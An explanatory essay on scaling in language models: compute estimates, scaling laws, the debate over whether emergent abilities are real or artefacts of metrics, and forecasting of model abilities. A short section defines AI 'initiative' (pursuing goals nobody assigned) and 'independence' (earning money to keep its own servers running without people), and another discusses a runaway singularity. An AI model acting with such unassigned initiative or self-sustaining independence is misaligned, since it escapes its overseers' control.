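# Could scaling up a text-trained AI model give it autonomy and an understanding of images, and how much computing power would that take?

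## What exactly is being asked?

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. In May 2020 OpenAI announced GPT-3, a language model more than a hundred times the size of its predecessor, GPT-2. OpenAI had changed little apart from the scale, but GPT-3 could do things that nobody had set out to teach it, such as adding three-digit numbers and unscrambling anagrams. So people began to ask whether a large enough text model would begin to understand pictures and act on its own, and how much computing power that would take.

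That sounds like one question, but it bundles together several. Pulling them apart takes a little vocabulary and one short formula.

### Prediction, parameters and loss

Before training, software splits the text into tokens, usually words or parts of words. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. After "the cat sat on the", a good model assigns a high probability to "mat" and a very low one to "parliament".

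Those probabilities depend on the network's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, of which GPT-3 has 175 billion. They start out random. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, explains that programmers don't write in facts such as apples growing on trees. A procedure called backpropagation calculates which way to adjust each parameter to make the token that really came next more probable. Repeating this over a few hundred billion tokens produces a base model, which has been trained only to predict text and not yet to follow instructions or act.

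The loss measures how badly the model predicts. For a text of $D$ tokens $x_1, \dots, x_D$ it is

$$L = -\frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}),$$

the average of minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each correct token. Certainty in the right token costs nothing, and a coin-flip between two candidates costs one bit (or 0.69 nats, if the logarithm is the natural one).

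In *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), the pseudonymous writer Gwern explained why lowering this number could produce something like knowledge, by describing what a model learns as its loss falls. A model that guesses at random has a loss of 8 bits per character. One that has learned that "e" is more common than "z", and that spaces appear every five characters or so, gets to about 5. Learning which words exist brings the loss to 3 or 4, and at around 2 the sentences start to make sense. People score about 0.7. The later gains are tiny. For example, a model that always picks the right pronoun for a woman called Janelle beats one that picks at random by less than 0.02 bits per character. But Gwern argues that a model can only make those last gains by getting hard things right, such as keeping track of who is alive, or knowing that ice cream in a freezer won't melt. Gwern also gives the obvious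 reply that a very low loss might well require intelligence, but there may not be enough text, or large enough computers, for training to reach it.

### Counting the arithmetic

Training compute is the total arithmetic that goes into training a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. For a model with $N$ parameters and $D$ training tokens,

$$C \approx 6ND.$$

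The six is the number of operations per parameter for each token. When a token passes forward through the network, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. Working backwards to find how each parameter should change takes about twice as many operations, which adds four.

According to Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced GPT-3, OpenAI trained its 175 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens. So

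$$C \approx 6 \times (1.75\times10^{11}) \times (3\times10^{11}) \approx 3\times10^{23}\ \text{FLOP}.$$

A machine doing a million billion operations a second would need about ten years for that. The formula leaves out the step in which the network compares tokens with one another. That step usually makes up less than a tenth of the total, which hardly matters when estimates of the compute for autonomy differ by many orders of magnitude (factors of ten). The formula also covers only training. Running the finished model takes further compute, called inference compute, of roughly $2N$ operations per token, or 350 billion for GPT-3.

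The formula leaves open how to split compute between parameters and data. In 2020, OpenAI's researchers wrongly thought most of any extra compute should go into parameters. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) found that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion, and tested this with Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens. That is 20 tokens per parameter, compared with fewer than two for GPT-3. Chinchilla outperformed Gopher, a model about four times its size trained with a similar amount of compute. In the older debate, "bigger" usually means more parameters, but parameter count alone is a poor guide to how much training a model has had.

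### What a scaling law predicts, and what it leaves out

A scaling law is a fitted formula for how loss falls as parameters, data and compute grow. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with anything from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters and found that, for compute spent well,

$$L(C) = \left(\frac{C_c}{C}\right)^{0.05},$$

where $C_c$ is a constant that depends on details such as the choice of tokens. Ten times the compute therefore lowers the loss by about 11%, and doubling the parameters (with plenty of data) lowers it by about 5%. These are modest returns, but very regular ones. The trend held over eight orders of magnitude of compute, and the GPT-3 models carried it on for two more with hardly any deviation.

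It can't go on forever, because no amount of training makes human writing fully predictable. Newer versions add a floor, $L_\infty$, giving $L(C) = L_\infty + AC^{-\alpha}$. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats even this formula as a local fit to experiments, not a universal theorem, with slopes that change from one setting to another.

No ability appears in these formulas. Kaplan and colleagues themselves wrote that smooth improvements in loss "may hide seemingly qualitative changes in capability". They compared this to economic growth, where a steady rise in the total doesn't show which inventions lie behind it.

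The GPT-3 experiments support this, since nobody could have predicted from the loss curve how differently scores would change from task to task. OpenAI trained eight models of different sizes on the same number of tokens, and their losses fall on one smooth curve. Scores on trivia questions also rose smoothly with size. But on three-digit addition, the 13-billion-parameter model got fewer than 10% right and the 175-billion-parameter model got 80%, though researchers have since disputed whether such a jump is real. All eight models failed when asked to spell words backwards.

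Gwern tried extrapolating anyway. A model with a thousand times GPT-3's compute should bring the loss down from about 1.73 to about 1.24. What would it then be able to do? Gwern's answer was "I don't know", and that nobody else seemed to know either. (Gwern also has GPT-3 halving GPT-2's loss, but the GPT-2 figure there is in bits and the GPT-3 figure in nats. With both in nats the drop is more like a quarter, which makes the change in abilities look more surprising.)

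### Where the question came from

People were struck by how GPT-3 picked up tasks. A user typed a few worked examples followed by an unfinished one, and the model completed it, with no change to its parameters. According to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), GPT-2 had mostly lacked this ability. Brown and colleagues checked whether GPT-3 had simply memorized its arithmetic answers. They found only 17 of their 2,000 three-digit addition problems in the training text, and the model's mistakes included failing to carry the one. On analogy questions from an old American college entrance exam, GPT-3 scored 65%, against 57% for the average applicant.

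"Abilities nobody trained it for" is still a slight overstatement. Nobody chose these tasks as targets, but the training text contained plenty of translation and some arithmetic. Brown and colleagues leave open to what extent the model learns a task on the spot or recognises it from training, and they suspect that the answer varies by task.

Reactions were mixed. Gwern's later essay *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* recalls an early consensus that the paper was a disappointment, a huge expense for moderate gains on benchmarks. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), a workshop report, describes it as remarkable that such abilities came from scale alone, and several contributors expected the trend to continue in much larger models.

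Gwern drew the boldest conclusion, the strong scaling hypothesis. It holds that once researchers have a network design that works at any size, they can simply train larger and larger versions, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on all the data. Gwern contrasted this with a weaker view, attributed to the AI company DeepMind, that researchers must still invent the parts of a mind one by one before scaling them up.

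The idea that text alone is enough goes further than even the strong version of the scaling hypothesis. Gwern called GPT-3's training data, which was internet text, "a single impoverished modality" (a modality is a kind of data, such as text, images or sound), and imagined successors that would also train on video, photographs and robotics.

Many researchers thought text-only training was a dead end. In *Experience Grounds Language*, Bisk, Holtzman and colleagues (2020) started from the claim that nobody can learn a language from the radio, which they said nearly every course in natural language processing (the study of how computers handle language) makes at some point. They argued that the internet has the same limitation. A system trained only on text lacks grounding, the connection between words and the things or experiences they refer to. They set out five levels of experience (small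 collections of text, the internet, perception, physical action, social life) and placed most current work on the second. They thought even a system that could see would probably be unable to determine whether a paper plate or a ceramic one makes the better frisbee, because it would never have thrown either.

They also thought that scaling up was bringing little further improvement. On LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage, models from 1.5 to 17 billion parameters had all scored within a few points of one another, the best at 68%. GPT-3 reached 76%, and 86% when the prompt included some examples, so the sceptics had extrapolated badly. But Brown and colleagues, who made GPT-3, largely agreed with the sceptics about grounding. They expected pure text prediction to run into limits, and suggested adding images and reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward.

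### Two kinds of threshold

Gwern's summary of the essay ends with the question of whether the 2020s would bring "sigmoid or singularity", meaning a curve that flattens out or one that runs away. The technological singularity usually means a hypothetical point after which technical progress speeds up beyond human control or prediction. Vinge (1993) made the term famous in *The Coming Technological Singularity* and expected the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. The predicted speed-up comes from feedback, because once something smarter than people drives progress, it also builds still smarter things, sooner each time. The statistician I. J. Good had argued much the same in 1965.

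People who talk about a model "crossing a threshold" may mean this, or may mean only that an ability shows up at some size and was absent below it. The two have little to do with each other, so a jump in a test score is not evidence of a coming singularity. GPT-3 could add three-digit numbers when smaller models couldn't, but that did not make the next model arrive any sooner. AI could also speed up AI research gradually, saving a few more hours of work each month until the process becomes self-reinforcing, without any single ability appearing suddenly.

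### Three kinds of autonomy

"Autonomy" is an even looser term. A robot running Google's SayCan system, which Gwern uses as an example, can often fetch a can of Coke when told to, with a language model helping to plan the steps. This is task autonomy, finishing assigned work without human help. If the robot started ordering more Coke for the kitchen without being asked, that would be initiative, the pursuit of goals that nobody assigned. If its owners vanished and it kept earning money to pay for its electricity, repairs and the servers its model runs on, it would have independence, the ability to keep itself running without human support.

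Initiative, self-sufficiency and the ability to do useful work can each exist without the others. A toddler has a lot of initiative but couldn't survive a week alone. A computer worm can keep running for years on other people's machines without being able to do any useful job.

Gwern argues that a model trained on human writing learns to imitate people who pursue goals, and so becomes an agent of sorts when prompted in the right way. This is a reasonable argument that text alone can produce some task autonomy. It is a much weaker argument for initiative, since the prompt still supplies the goal, and it has almost no bearing on independence, which depends on money, access and hardware as well as the model's abilities.

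### Two ways to understand an image

A person blind from birth can know that stop signs are red and octagonal, and that orange is closer to red than to blue. A text model can learn the same sort of thing. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model* (2026) compares text to a codebook that gives the labels and the relations between them, from which a model can work out which things resemble which, but leaves out the content of the entries, such as what red looks like.

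Interpreting an actual image requires information from that image. For example, text about stop signs can't tell someone whether a branch is hiding the stop sign in a particular photograph of a junction. GPT-3 had no ordinary way to attempt this task, because it accepts only text tokens.

In January 2021 OpenAI presented DALL·E, a model that produces pictures from written descriptions, and it was tempting to see this as GPT-3's abilities spilling over into vision. But OpenAI's *DALL·E* (2021) announcement describes a version of GPT-3 with 12 billion parameters, less than a tenth of the original's size, trained on pairs of texts and images. A much smaller model could handle pictures because OpenAI had trained it on pictures. (It made images and didn't interpret them, so it answers only part of the question.)

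### The separate claims

Taken apart, the original question contains six claims:

1. Some abilities appear abruptly at a certain scale, and smaller models give no warning of them.
2. Text alone can teach a model how things look.
3. Text alone, given enough scale, can make a model able to interpret an actual image.
4. Scale turns a system that predicts text into one that acts autonomously, whether that means task autonomy, initiative or independence.
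5. Autonomy of a given kind arrives at some particular amount of training compute, which people can estimate in advance.
6. Once a model has passed that point, AI progress begins to feed on itself.

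## Do new abilities appear suddenly as models grow?

By 2022 researchers had dozens of results like GPT-3's leap in three-digit addition, in which scores stay near zero for one model size after another and then shoot up. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, surveyed them and gave what became the usual definition: an ability is emergent if smaller models don't have it and larger models do. They added that nobody could therefore have predicted it just by extrapolating from the smaller models. (This doesn't strictly follow. A toddler can't reach the top shelf, but anyone with a growth chart can estimate when that will change.)

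### The original evidence

Wei and colleagues mostly reused published scores. For each task, they plotted score against training compute for families of models such as GPT-3, DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla, and Google's LaMDA and PaLM. They looked for tasks where scores stay at the level of random guessing and then rise well above it as compute increases.

The 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, trained with about $2.3\times10^{22}$ FLOP, was the first version to rise above near-zero accuracy on three-digit addition and subtraction. It still got more than nine in ten of the addition problems wrong, so the survey's thresholds mark the first signs of an ability, not mastery. Progress on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects from history to law, took more compute. Models with around 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while those trained with 3 to 5 ×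 10²³ FLOP did much better.

The most striking case is Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 and Chinchilla never beat chance on it. GPT-3's makers suspected that GPT-3 failed because it only reads from left to right, and suggested training a model of similar size that reads in both directions. But PaLM, which also reads from left to right, beat chance once Google scaled it up to 540 billion parameters and $2.5\times10^{24}$ FLOP.

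This is good evidence that more scale can succeed where experts expect to need a new design. It is weaker evidence of a sudden jump, because the next-largest PaLM model had 62 billion parameters, and steady improvement across that nearly ninefold gap would look the same on the plot.

### Ten tokens in a row

Wei and colleagues also noticed a possible problem with the scoring. On six tasks from BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced collection of over 200 tests, small models assigned more probability to the correct answers as they grew, even while their scores stayed flat. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo developed this into a rival explanation in their 2023 paper *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* They argued that models improve smoothly and that the researcher's choice of metric creates the jump.

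Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right with probability $p$, and mistakes are independent, the whole answer is right with probability $p^{10}$.

| Chance of getting each token right | Chance of getting all ten right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 5 |
| 80% | 11% | 2 |
| 90% | 35% | 1 |
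| 95% | 60% | 0.5 |

Going from 50% to 80% per token removes three of the five mistakes, but the score only rises from almost nothing to 11%. Going from 80% to 95% removes just one and a half more, and the score leaps to 60%. In terms of the loss per token, $L = -\ln p$, the score on an answer of $n$ tokens is

$$p^n = e^{-nL}.$$

Under a scaling law, $L$ falls smoothly as the model grows. When the $n$ in the exponent is large, this smooth fall produces a curve that stays near zero and then rises steeply.

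Small tests make it look even more sudden. On a test of 100 questions, a model with a 0.1% chance of getting each one right will score exactly zero about nine times in ten, and the researcher will conclude that it can't do the task at all. (Real mistakes aren't independent, as Schaeffer and colleagues admit. They only need the curve to have roughly the right shape.)

They tested the idea on the GPT-3 family by having the models multiply pairs of two-digit numbers and add pairs of four-digit ones. When they counted only fully correct answers, performance showed the familiar leap for answers of four or five digits. Then they scored the same outputs by how many tokens one would have to add, delete or change to reach the correct answer. On that measure the leap disappeared and performance improved steadily with size. When they generated more test questions, even the smallest model got more of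 them fully right than chance would predict.

They also examined the abilities that earlier researchers had labelled emergent on BIG-Bench. Over 92% of them appeared under two metrics, one requiring an exact match with the right answer and the other giving a point only if the model ranks the right option first. That figure would be more informative if we knew how often BIG-Bench uses those two metrics, because metrics used for most of the tests would also account for most of the jumps. Rescoring the same tasks was a better test. For LaMDA, whose outputs were public, the jumps disappeared under a metric that accounts for the probability the model gave each option.

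Schaeffer and colleagues also raised the problem of searching through so many results. With at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about ten model families, some combinations will show a jump by luck. (They put the number of combinations at around a million, though their own figures multiply to about 88,000.)

Nobody seemed to have reported emergent abilities in vision models, which Stanford's AI institute, HAI, explains by saying that vision researchers didn't use such harsh metrics. So Schaeffer and colleagues applied harsh metrics to vision models. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted the photographs whose error fell below a chosen cutoff, the networks seemed to acquire the ability suddenly. They got the same effect with handwritten characters by giving a point only when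 a network classified several in a row correctly.

These experiments prove that scoring can create a jump where the underlying improvement is smooth, but not that it created every jump seen in language models. Schaeffer and colleagues say they aren't claiming that it did.

### When only the right answer counts

One reply is that harsh metrics are often the ones people care about. According to Quanta Magazine, Wei considers the earlier findings sound because only the right answer matters in arithmetic. For example, someone who adds 4,812 and 3,655 and gets 2,467 has only one digit wrong but is off by 6,000.

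Barak makes a related argument in the blog post *Emergent abilities and grokking*, using the example of an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The athlete's jumps get steadily higher with training, but the probability of clearing the hurdle goes from almost zero to almost one over a short period. For the race, only clearing the hurdle matters. Barak thinks much of reasoning is like this, because a long argument needs every step to be right.

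The same arithmetic applies to any long task that a system has to finish alone. If a task takes 100 steps and any error makes it fail, 99% reliability per step gives a 37% chance of success, and 99.9% gives 90%. An improvement that is barely noticeable on a single step could therefore make an assistant useful for long tasks.

This reply holds that the jumps matter but concedes much about what causes them. If Barak's account covers every case, nothing sudden happens inside the model, and a researcher who measured the individual steps would see the ability coming. But people often don't know how to break a complex task into steps until they have solved it.

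In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei also finds these abilities notable because the models' developers did not specify them. This is true whichever metric is used, but it has no bearing on how suddenly the abilities appear.

### Jumps that survive a smoother score

Scores on some tasks stay flat and then rise sharply, even on a smooth metric. For *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models with between 300 million and 32 billion parameters, all on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They tested the models on twelve sets of questions and compared the scores with each model's loss instead of its size.

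On eight of the twelve tests, including trivia and reading comprehension, scores rose steadily from the start. On the other four, two broad exams and two sets of mathematical word problems, every model performed at chance until its loss fell to about 2.2, and then scores began to climb. Models of different sizes followed the same curve, so a small model with a lot of training did as well as a larger one that had reached the same loss with less training.

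Du and colleagues repeated the analysis of the two exams with two smooth metrics. The first, the probability the model assigned to the right option, stayed flat and then rose at the same point as before. The second was the Brier score, an error measure that Schaeffer and colleagues had used. It adds up the squared gaps between the model's probabilities and the correct values (one for the right option, zero for the others), so lower is better. This score improved above the threshold, which seems to support Schaeffer and colleagues.

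But a model can improve its Brier score without learning any answers. With four options, a model that puts all its confidence in one of them at random scores 1.5 on average. If it merely learns to hedge and gives each option 25%, it scores

$$(1-0.25)^2 + 3\times(0.25)^2 = 0.75.$$

Du and colleagues found that the Brier score did not get better than this 0.75 until the loss reached the threshold. The earlier improvement was consistent with the models learning to hedge.

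Their result is a threshold, though not much of a jump. Scores bend upward at a loss of about 2.2 and then climb gradually. Nor does the 2.2 carry over to other models, because loss depends on the training text and on how the software splits it into tokens. It also isn't a size. If $\eta$ is the threshold loss, and the number of training tokens is fixed so that $L(N) = L_\infty + (N_0/N)^{\alpha}$, the model reaches the threshold at

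$$N = N_0\,(\eta - L_\infty)^{-1/\alpha}$$

parameters. Train on more text and the required size falls. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internals of AI models, concludes that the choice of metric accounts for some of the reported cases and not all of them.

### The same model, trained again

In nearly all of this evidence, each point on a scaling plot is a single sample, because training a large model is so expensive that developers usually do it only once per size. This is a weakness because training involves chance. A number called the random seed determines the parameters' starting values and the order of the data, so a different seed gives a somewhat different model.

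In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) studied the results of training the same model many times. Most of their models were tiny. In one experiment, they trained models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. They used 200 different seeds at every model size.

At many sizes, the models fell into two groups, one that could do the longer sums and one that couldn't. As the models got bigger, the most common score jumped from low to high. But the share of models scoring above 20% rose more gradually, and the average score among those models mostly did too.

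An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose a successful model scores 90% and a failed one 5%, and the chance of success at four increasing sizes is 10%, 30%, 60% and 90%. The average score rises fairly evenly, from 13.5% to 30.5%, 56% and 81.5%, but the most common score is 5% at the two smaller sizes and 90% at the two larger ones. A developer who trains one model of each size will almost certainly see a sudden leap, most likely between the second and third, and may well conclude that the ability requires a model of the size just after the leap.

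In these experiments, the same task could show either a sharp leap or a steady improvement, depending on which seeds the researchers compared. The pass-or-fail score didn't create the split between the two groups, because the split remained when Zhao and colleagues instead measured the loss on the worst token in each answer.

Size mattered as well as chance. Models with a single layer never managed the longer sums, however wide they were, even though they were perfect on sums of familiar length. The first good models appeared abruptly at three layers. Models needed a minimum size to succeed, but it was well below the size at which most of them did.

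Zhao and colleagues could not feasibly train a full language model from scratch hundreds of times, so they took two of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, and randomized the final attention layer and the output layer. They then retrained the models on news articles mixed with MMLU exam questions, using 80 random seeds for each mixture. When MMLU questions made up 10% of the mixture, the smaller model's runs split into a group scoring near 0% and a group scoring 25% or more. The larger model consistently scored around 25% or higher. The loss on the MMLU answers also split into groups, while the distribution of loss on the training text had a single smooth peak.

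This part is less impressive than it may sound. Guessing gets 25% on MMLU, so the groups differed mostly in whether a model had learned to answer with a valid option. The 80 versions also started out sharing most of their parameters.

In a grammar experiment, a bigger model could do worse. The task was to turn statements into questions, such as "the dog that is barking can swim" into "can the dog that is barking swim?" A model that has learned the wrong rule moves the first auxiliary verb to the front and produces "is the dog that barking can swim?" Models with three layers all scored around 70%. Increasing the number of layers to six made each model more consistent in the rule it applied. Most scored 100%, but a few settled on the wrong rule and scored 0%.

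### What changes inside the model

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, June 2026) offers an explanation of the role of luck, based on attention, the step in which the network compares tokens with one another. Each layer contains several attention heads, and each head gives the earlier tokens weights that set how much information it takes from each. An attention pattern is sparse if only a few tokens matter.

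They studied Pythia, a family of openly available language models, at five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters. For each size they had ten training runs with different random seeds, with copies of the model saved throughout training. In one test, they gave the model a string of digits followed by the same string without its last digit, and checked whether the model's top prediction was the missing digit.

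Some of the smaller models never learned to do this. At 160 and 410 million parameters all ten did, and on average larger models learned it earlier in training. In the run they plotted, the probability of the correct digit stayed very low and then shot up between one saved copy and the next. This is a smooth metric applied to a single token, so the ten-token argument can't explain it. (For most of training the saved copies are 1,000 steps apart, out of 143,000, so "suddenly" means within less than 1% of the run.)

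The researchers then took the copy from just before the jump and made some of its attention heads use the patterns from just after it, without changing the parameters. Changing the 16 heads with the largest effects recovered most of the missing ability. In the digit task, one of these heads had learned to look at the previous token and another to find the token to copy, and the model needed both. The researchers chose the heads for their effects, so the result doesn't show that any 16 would work. But it is much better evidence than a correlation, because supplying the patterns produced the ability early.

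An artificial task in the same paper suggests why a model might learn such patterns suddenly. The model sees 16 random bits and has to produce 16 more, each of which depends on whether the number of ones among three particular input bits is odd or even. The model isn't told which three. Finding two of them doesn't help it predict the output, because the third is random and can still change the result. Training therefore gets little signal from a partly right pattern. The loss stayed flat for long stretches and then dropped. The researchers examined one drop and found that it happened as two heads together found the right inputs for one output bit.

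The task is also harder to learn when there are more possible combinations of bits to search. There are 560 ways to choose 3 bits from 16 but 12,870 ways to choose 8, and the models had the most trouble when about half the bits mattered. When Baherwani and colleagues nudged the attention heads towards the right bits, the models learned the task smoothly and almost at once.

They suspect that larger models succeed more often partly because they have more heads, each of which could learn a useful pattern. More heads did help on their artificial tasks, but the network's design also mattered. On the bits task, a different kind of network called MLP-Mixer learned about ten times faster than the standard design, though it did worse on another task. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026), a separate theoretical study, found that the standard form of attention learned to copy through a sharp drop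 in loss, while a simplified form had a less abrupt transition.

The Pythia experiments cover only simple skills in models with fewer than half a billion parameters. They also test one example at a time. The jump comes at different moments for different examples of the same task, so an average over many examples would look smoother.

Other skills seem to develop without sudden jumps. In *Convergent Evolution* (2026), models trained on ordinary text developed their internal representations of numbers gradually. Models trained only on addition also improved smoothly on nine-digit sums. But on three-digit sums, one model suddenly improved on unfamiliar problems, while another, trained with a different random seed, never did better than chance.

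Nobody has a good rule for predicting which skills will appear suddenly. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) found that during a single training run, distinctions that depend on one word appeared in steps, while those that require combining several words appeared gradually. One might expect nearly the opposite from the attention experiments, where the need to combine information from several places makes learning abrupt.

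### How jumps can add up to a smooth curve

If models learn some skills abruptly, it may seem odd that their loss falls so smoothly. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, showed that there need be no conflict. They suppose that what a model learns comes in separate pieces, which they call quanta. Each is a fact or a skill that the model has either learned or not. Some are useful all the time and others hardly ever. If the pieces are ranked from most to least used, the $k$-th one helps with a fraction

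$$p_k \propto k^{-(\alpha+1)}$$

of predictions, and models learn the common ones first.

Suppose the loss on a prediction is $b$ before the model learns the relevant piece and $a$ afterwards. Once it has learned the first $n$ pieces, its average loss is

$$L_n = a\sum_{k\le n}p_k + b\sum_{k>n}p_k \approx a + c\,n^{-\alpha},$$

where $c$ is a constant. If every piece takes up the same number of parameters, $n$ grows in proportion to the size of the model, and this becomes the familiar scaling law with a floor. Each new piece makes all the difference to the predictions that need it, but those are such a small part of the total that the average barely moves. With $\alpha = 0.4$, for example, the hundredth piece comes up about 630 times less often than the first.

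Michaud and colleagues built an artificial dataset with 500 small tasks whose frequencies followed this pattern. A network's loss on each task stayed flat and then dropped, at a different time for each task, while its overall loss fell smoothly.

The pattern is less clear in real language. Across the Pythia models, the loss on some tokens fell suddenly at a particular size, but on most tokens it fell at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues suggest that predicting those tokens depends on several pieces. That is possible, but ordinary gradual learning would look much the same. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) finds that the theory accurately predicts how loss falls with the number of parameters but usually underestimates how quickly it falls during training. The theory is best treated as proof that sudden gains and a smooth average can coexist, not as an established account of how language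 models learn.

There is also more direct evidence that smooth averages conceal jumps. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) describes a language model whose overall loss fell gradually while its performance on phrases showed clear transitions. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025) separates the loss by individual example and then more finely, and finds many breakthroughs that don't show in the total because they happen at different times.

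Whether a broad ability appears suddenly depends largely on how its component skills combine. An exam score averages over thousands of questions that draw on different skills, so it tends to rise smoothly even if each skill appears suddenly. But when a job requires several skills at once, a model will fail at it until it has them all.

### What kind of threshold is it?

The idea that an ability appears at a fixed model size has held up worst. Wei and colleagues never believed it, and their survey contains good counterexamples. On 14 BIG-Bench tasks, PaLM with 62 billion parameters beat chance, while the larger LaMDA (137 billion) and GPT-3 (175 billion) did not. One group found that training models to follow written instructions helped only at 68 billion parameters or more, but another soon got it to work with 11 billion. Du and colleagues point out that Meta's LLaMA-13B outperformed GPT-3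 on MMLU with less than a tenth of the parameters and less training compute, because it was trained on more text with better filtering.

The way models are scored explains many of the published jumps in ability, but it is hard to say how many. Schaeffer and colleagues found that 92% of the jumps appeared under two harsh metrics. Zhao and colleagues take this to mean that only the other 8% are still emergent. That reads too much into the number, because Schaeffer and colleagues didn't rescore all of the 92%, and some of those jumps might have remained if they had.

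For the jumps that remain, the evidence fits a gradual rise in the chance of learning a skill better than a sudden switch at one size. A model below some minimum size can't learn the skill. Above that minimum, larger models are more likely to learn it, and better data or a better design can improve the odds at any given size. If this is right, one model's failure is weak evidence about what other models of its size can learn, and there is no single size at which models gain even one particular skill.

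It is uncertain how far this extends. The repeated-training experiments tested skills such as adding, copying and answering in the right format, and their largest model had 1.5 billion parameters, less than a hundredth of GPT-3's. Nobody has trained a frontier model a hundred times to measure how often it learns a harder skill.

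## Can the scale at which an ability appears be predicted?

Developers can predict a large model's loss very accurately. Marin, an open research project, trained a series of models called Delphi. The largest has 25 billion parameters and was trained with $10^{23}$ FLOP, about a third of GPT-3's compute. According to the Marin Community's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, the notes for one of the smaller models, the team registered a forecast of the largest model's loss in advance. The forecast used 1/300 of the run's compute and was off by less than 0.2%. *Meta Models* (2026) has since roughly halved the average error on the seven largest runs by using a general-purpose prediction model to correct the fitted curve.

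The same model's abilities are much harder to predict. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, Van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) looked at GSM8K, a set of primary-school maths problems. The largest Delphi model solves 25.9% of them. When they extrapolated from smaller models' scores in the usual way, their forecast was 12 percentage points too low, even though they included models with a tenth of the largest model's compute.

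The loss is an average over all kinds of text, most of which has nothing to do with arithmetic, so two models can have the same loss and be good at different things. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, compared 18 models on six hard tests of maths, science, programming and professional knowledge. They checked whether the models with the lowest loss on ordinary web text also did best on the tests. The rank correlation was only 0.36, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. (These models came from six families with different training methods. Within a single family, loss is a better guide.)

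### From compute to loss to score

The usual remedy is to predict in two steps. A forecaster trains several small models and measures their loss on the correct answers to the test questions, instead of on general text. This gives a scaling law for that loss, $L$, of the same form as the one for general text. The forecaster then plots the small models' scores against their losses and fits an S-shaped curve, such as

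$$S(L) = s_0 + \frac{s_1 - s_0}{1+e^{k(L-L_0)}},$$

where $s_0$ is the score from guessing, $s_1$ is the highest score a model can reach, $L_0$ is the loss halfway up the rise and $k$ sets how steep the rise is. Putting the large model's compute into the scaling law gives a loss, and putting that loss into the curve gives a score.

This can work very well. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) used a version of it on 17 tasks to predict a model's score on a larger collection of tests. The forecast was 0.3837 and the model scored 0.3865.

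But where the curve is steep, it magnifies any error in the predicted loss. Halfway up, an error of $\Delta L$ in the loss changes the score by about $\tfrac{k}{4}(s_1-s_0)\,\Delta L$. If scores run from 0 to 100% and $k$ is 10, an error of 0.05 nats changes the score by about 12 points. Prediction is even harder if all the small models are still at the bottom of the curve, because the data then don't show where the rise begins or how steep it is. On AIME, an American maths contest, van Adrichem and colleagues fitted an ordinary S-curve to the two smallest models in Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. The curve predicted a score close to 100% for the version with 32 billion parameters, which scored 12%.

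Researchers at Apple tried leaving out the loss altogether. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, trained models of up to 17 billion parameters and fitted the share of right answers, $Q$, directly to compute:

$$-\ln Q = \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}}.$$

The direct formula's average relative error on larger, held-out models was 2.0%, compared with 6.4% to 6.7% for the two-step method. (Elsewhere they put the direct formula's error at 4.7%, so the gap may be smaller than it looks.) They extrapolated by a factor of 6.7 at most, and they left out any run that scored less than five points above chance. The formula also fitted well on eight of the tests when they trained models on a different dataset of only web text. But its constants have to be fitted again for each mixture of training data, and models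 trained without the added code and maths did no better than chance on code and maths tests.

### What OpenAI predicted about GPT-4

The best-known successful prediction extrapolated much further than a factor of 6.7. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes predicting GPT-4's loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of its compute, and its coding ability from models trained with at most a thousandth.

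The coding test was HumanEval, which asks for short Python functions. OpenAI estimated how often each model solved each problem over many attempts, and fitted

$$-\,\mathrm{average}\big[\ln(\text{pass rate})\big] = a\,C^{-k}.$$

Suppose a small model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts and a bigger one solves it once in 100. Both would almost always fail a single attempt, but their pass rates over many attempts already show a trend.

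OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty and registered its predictions before training finished. It published the result for the third-easiest group, where its prediction was very accurate. Its predictions for the other groups were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems.

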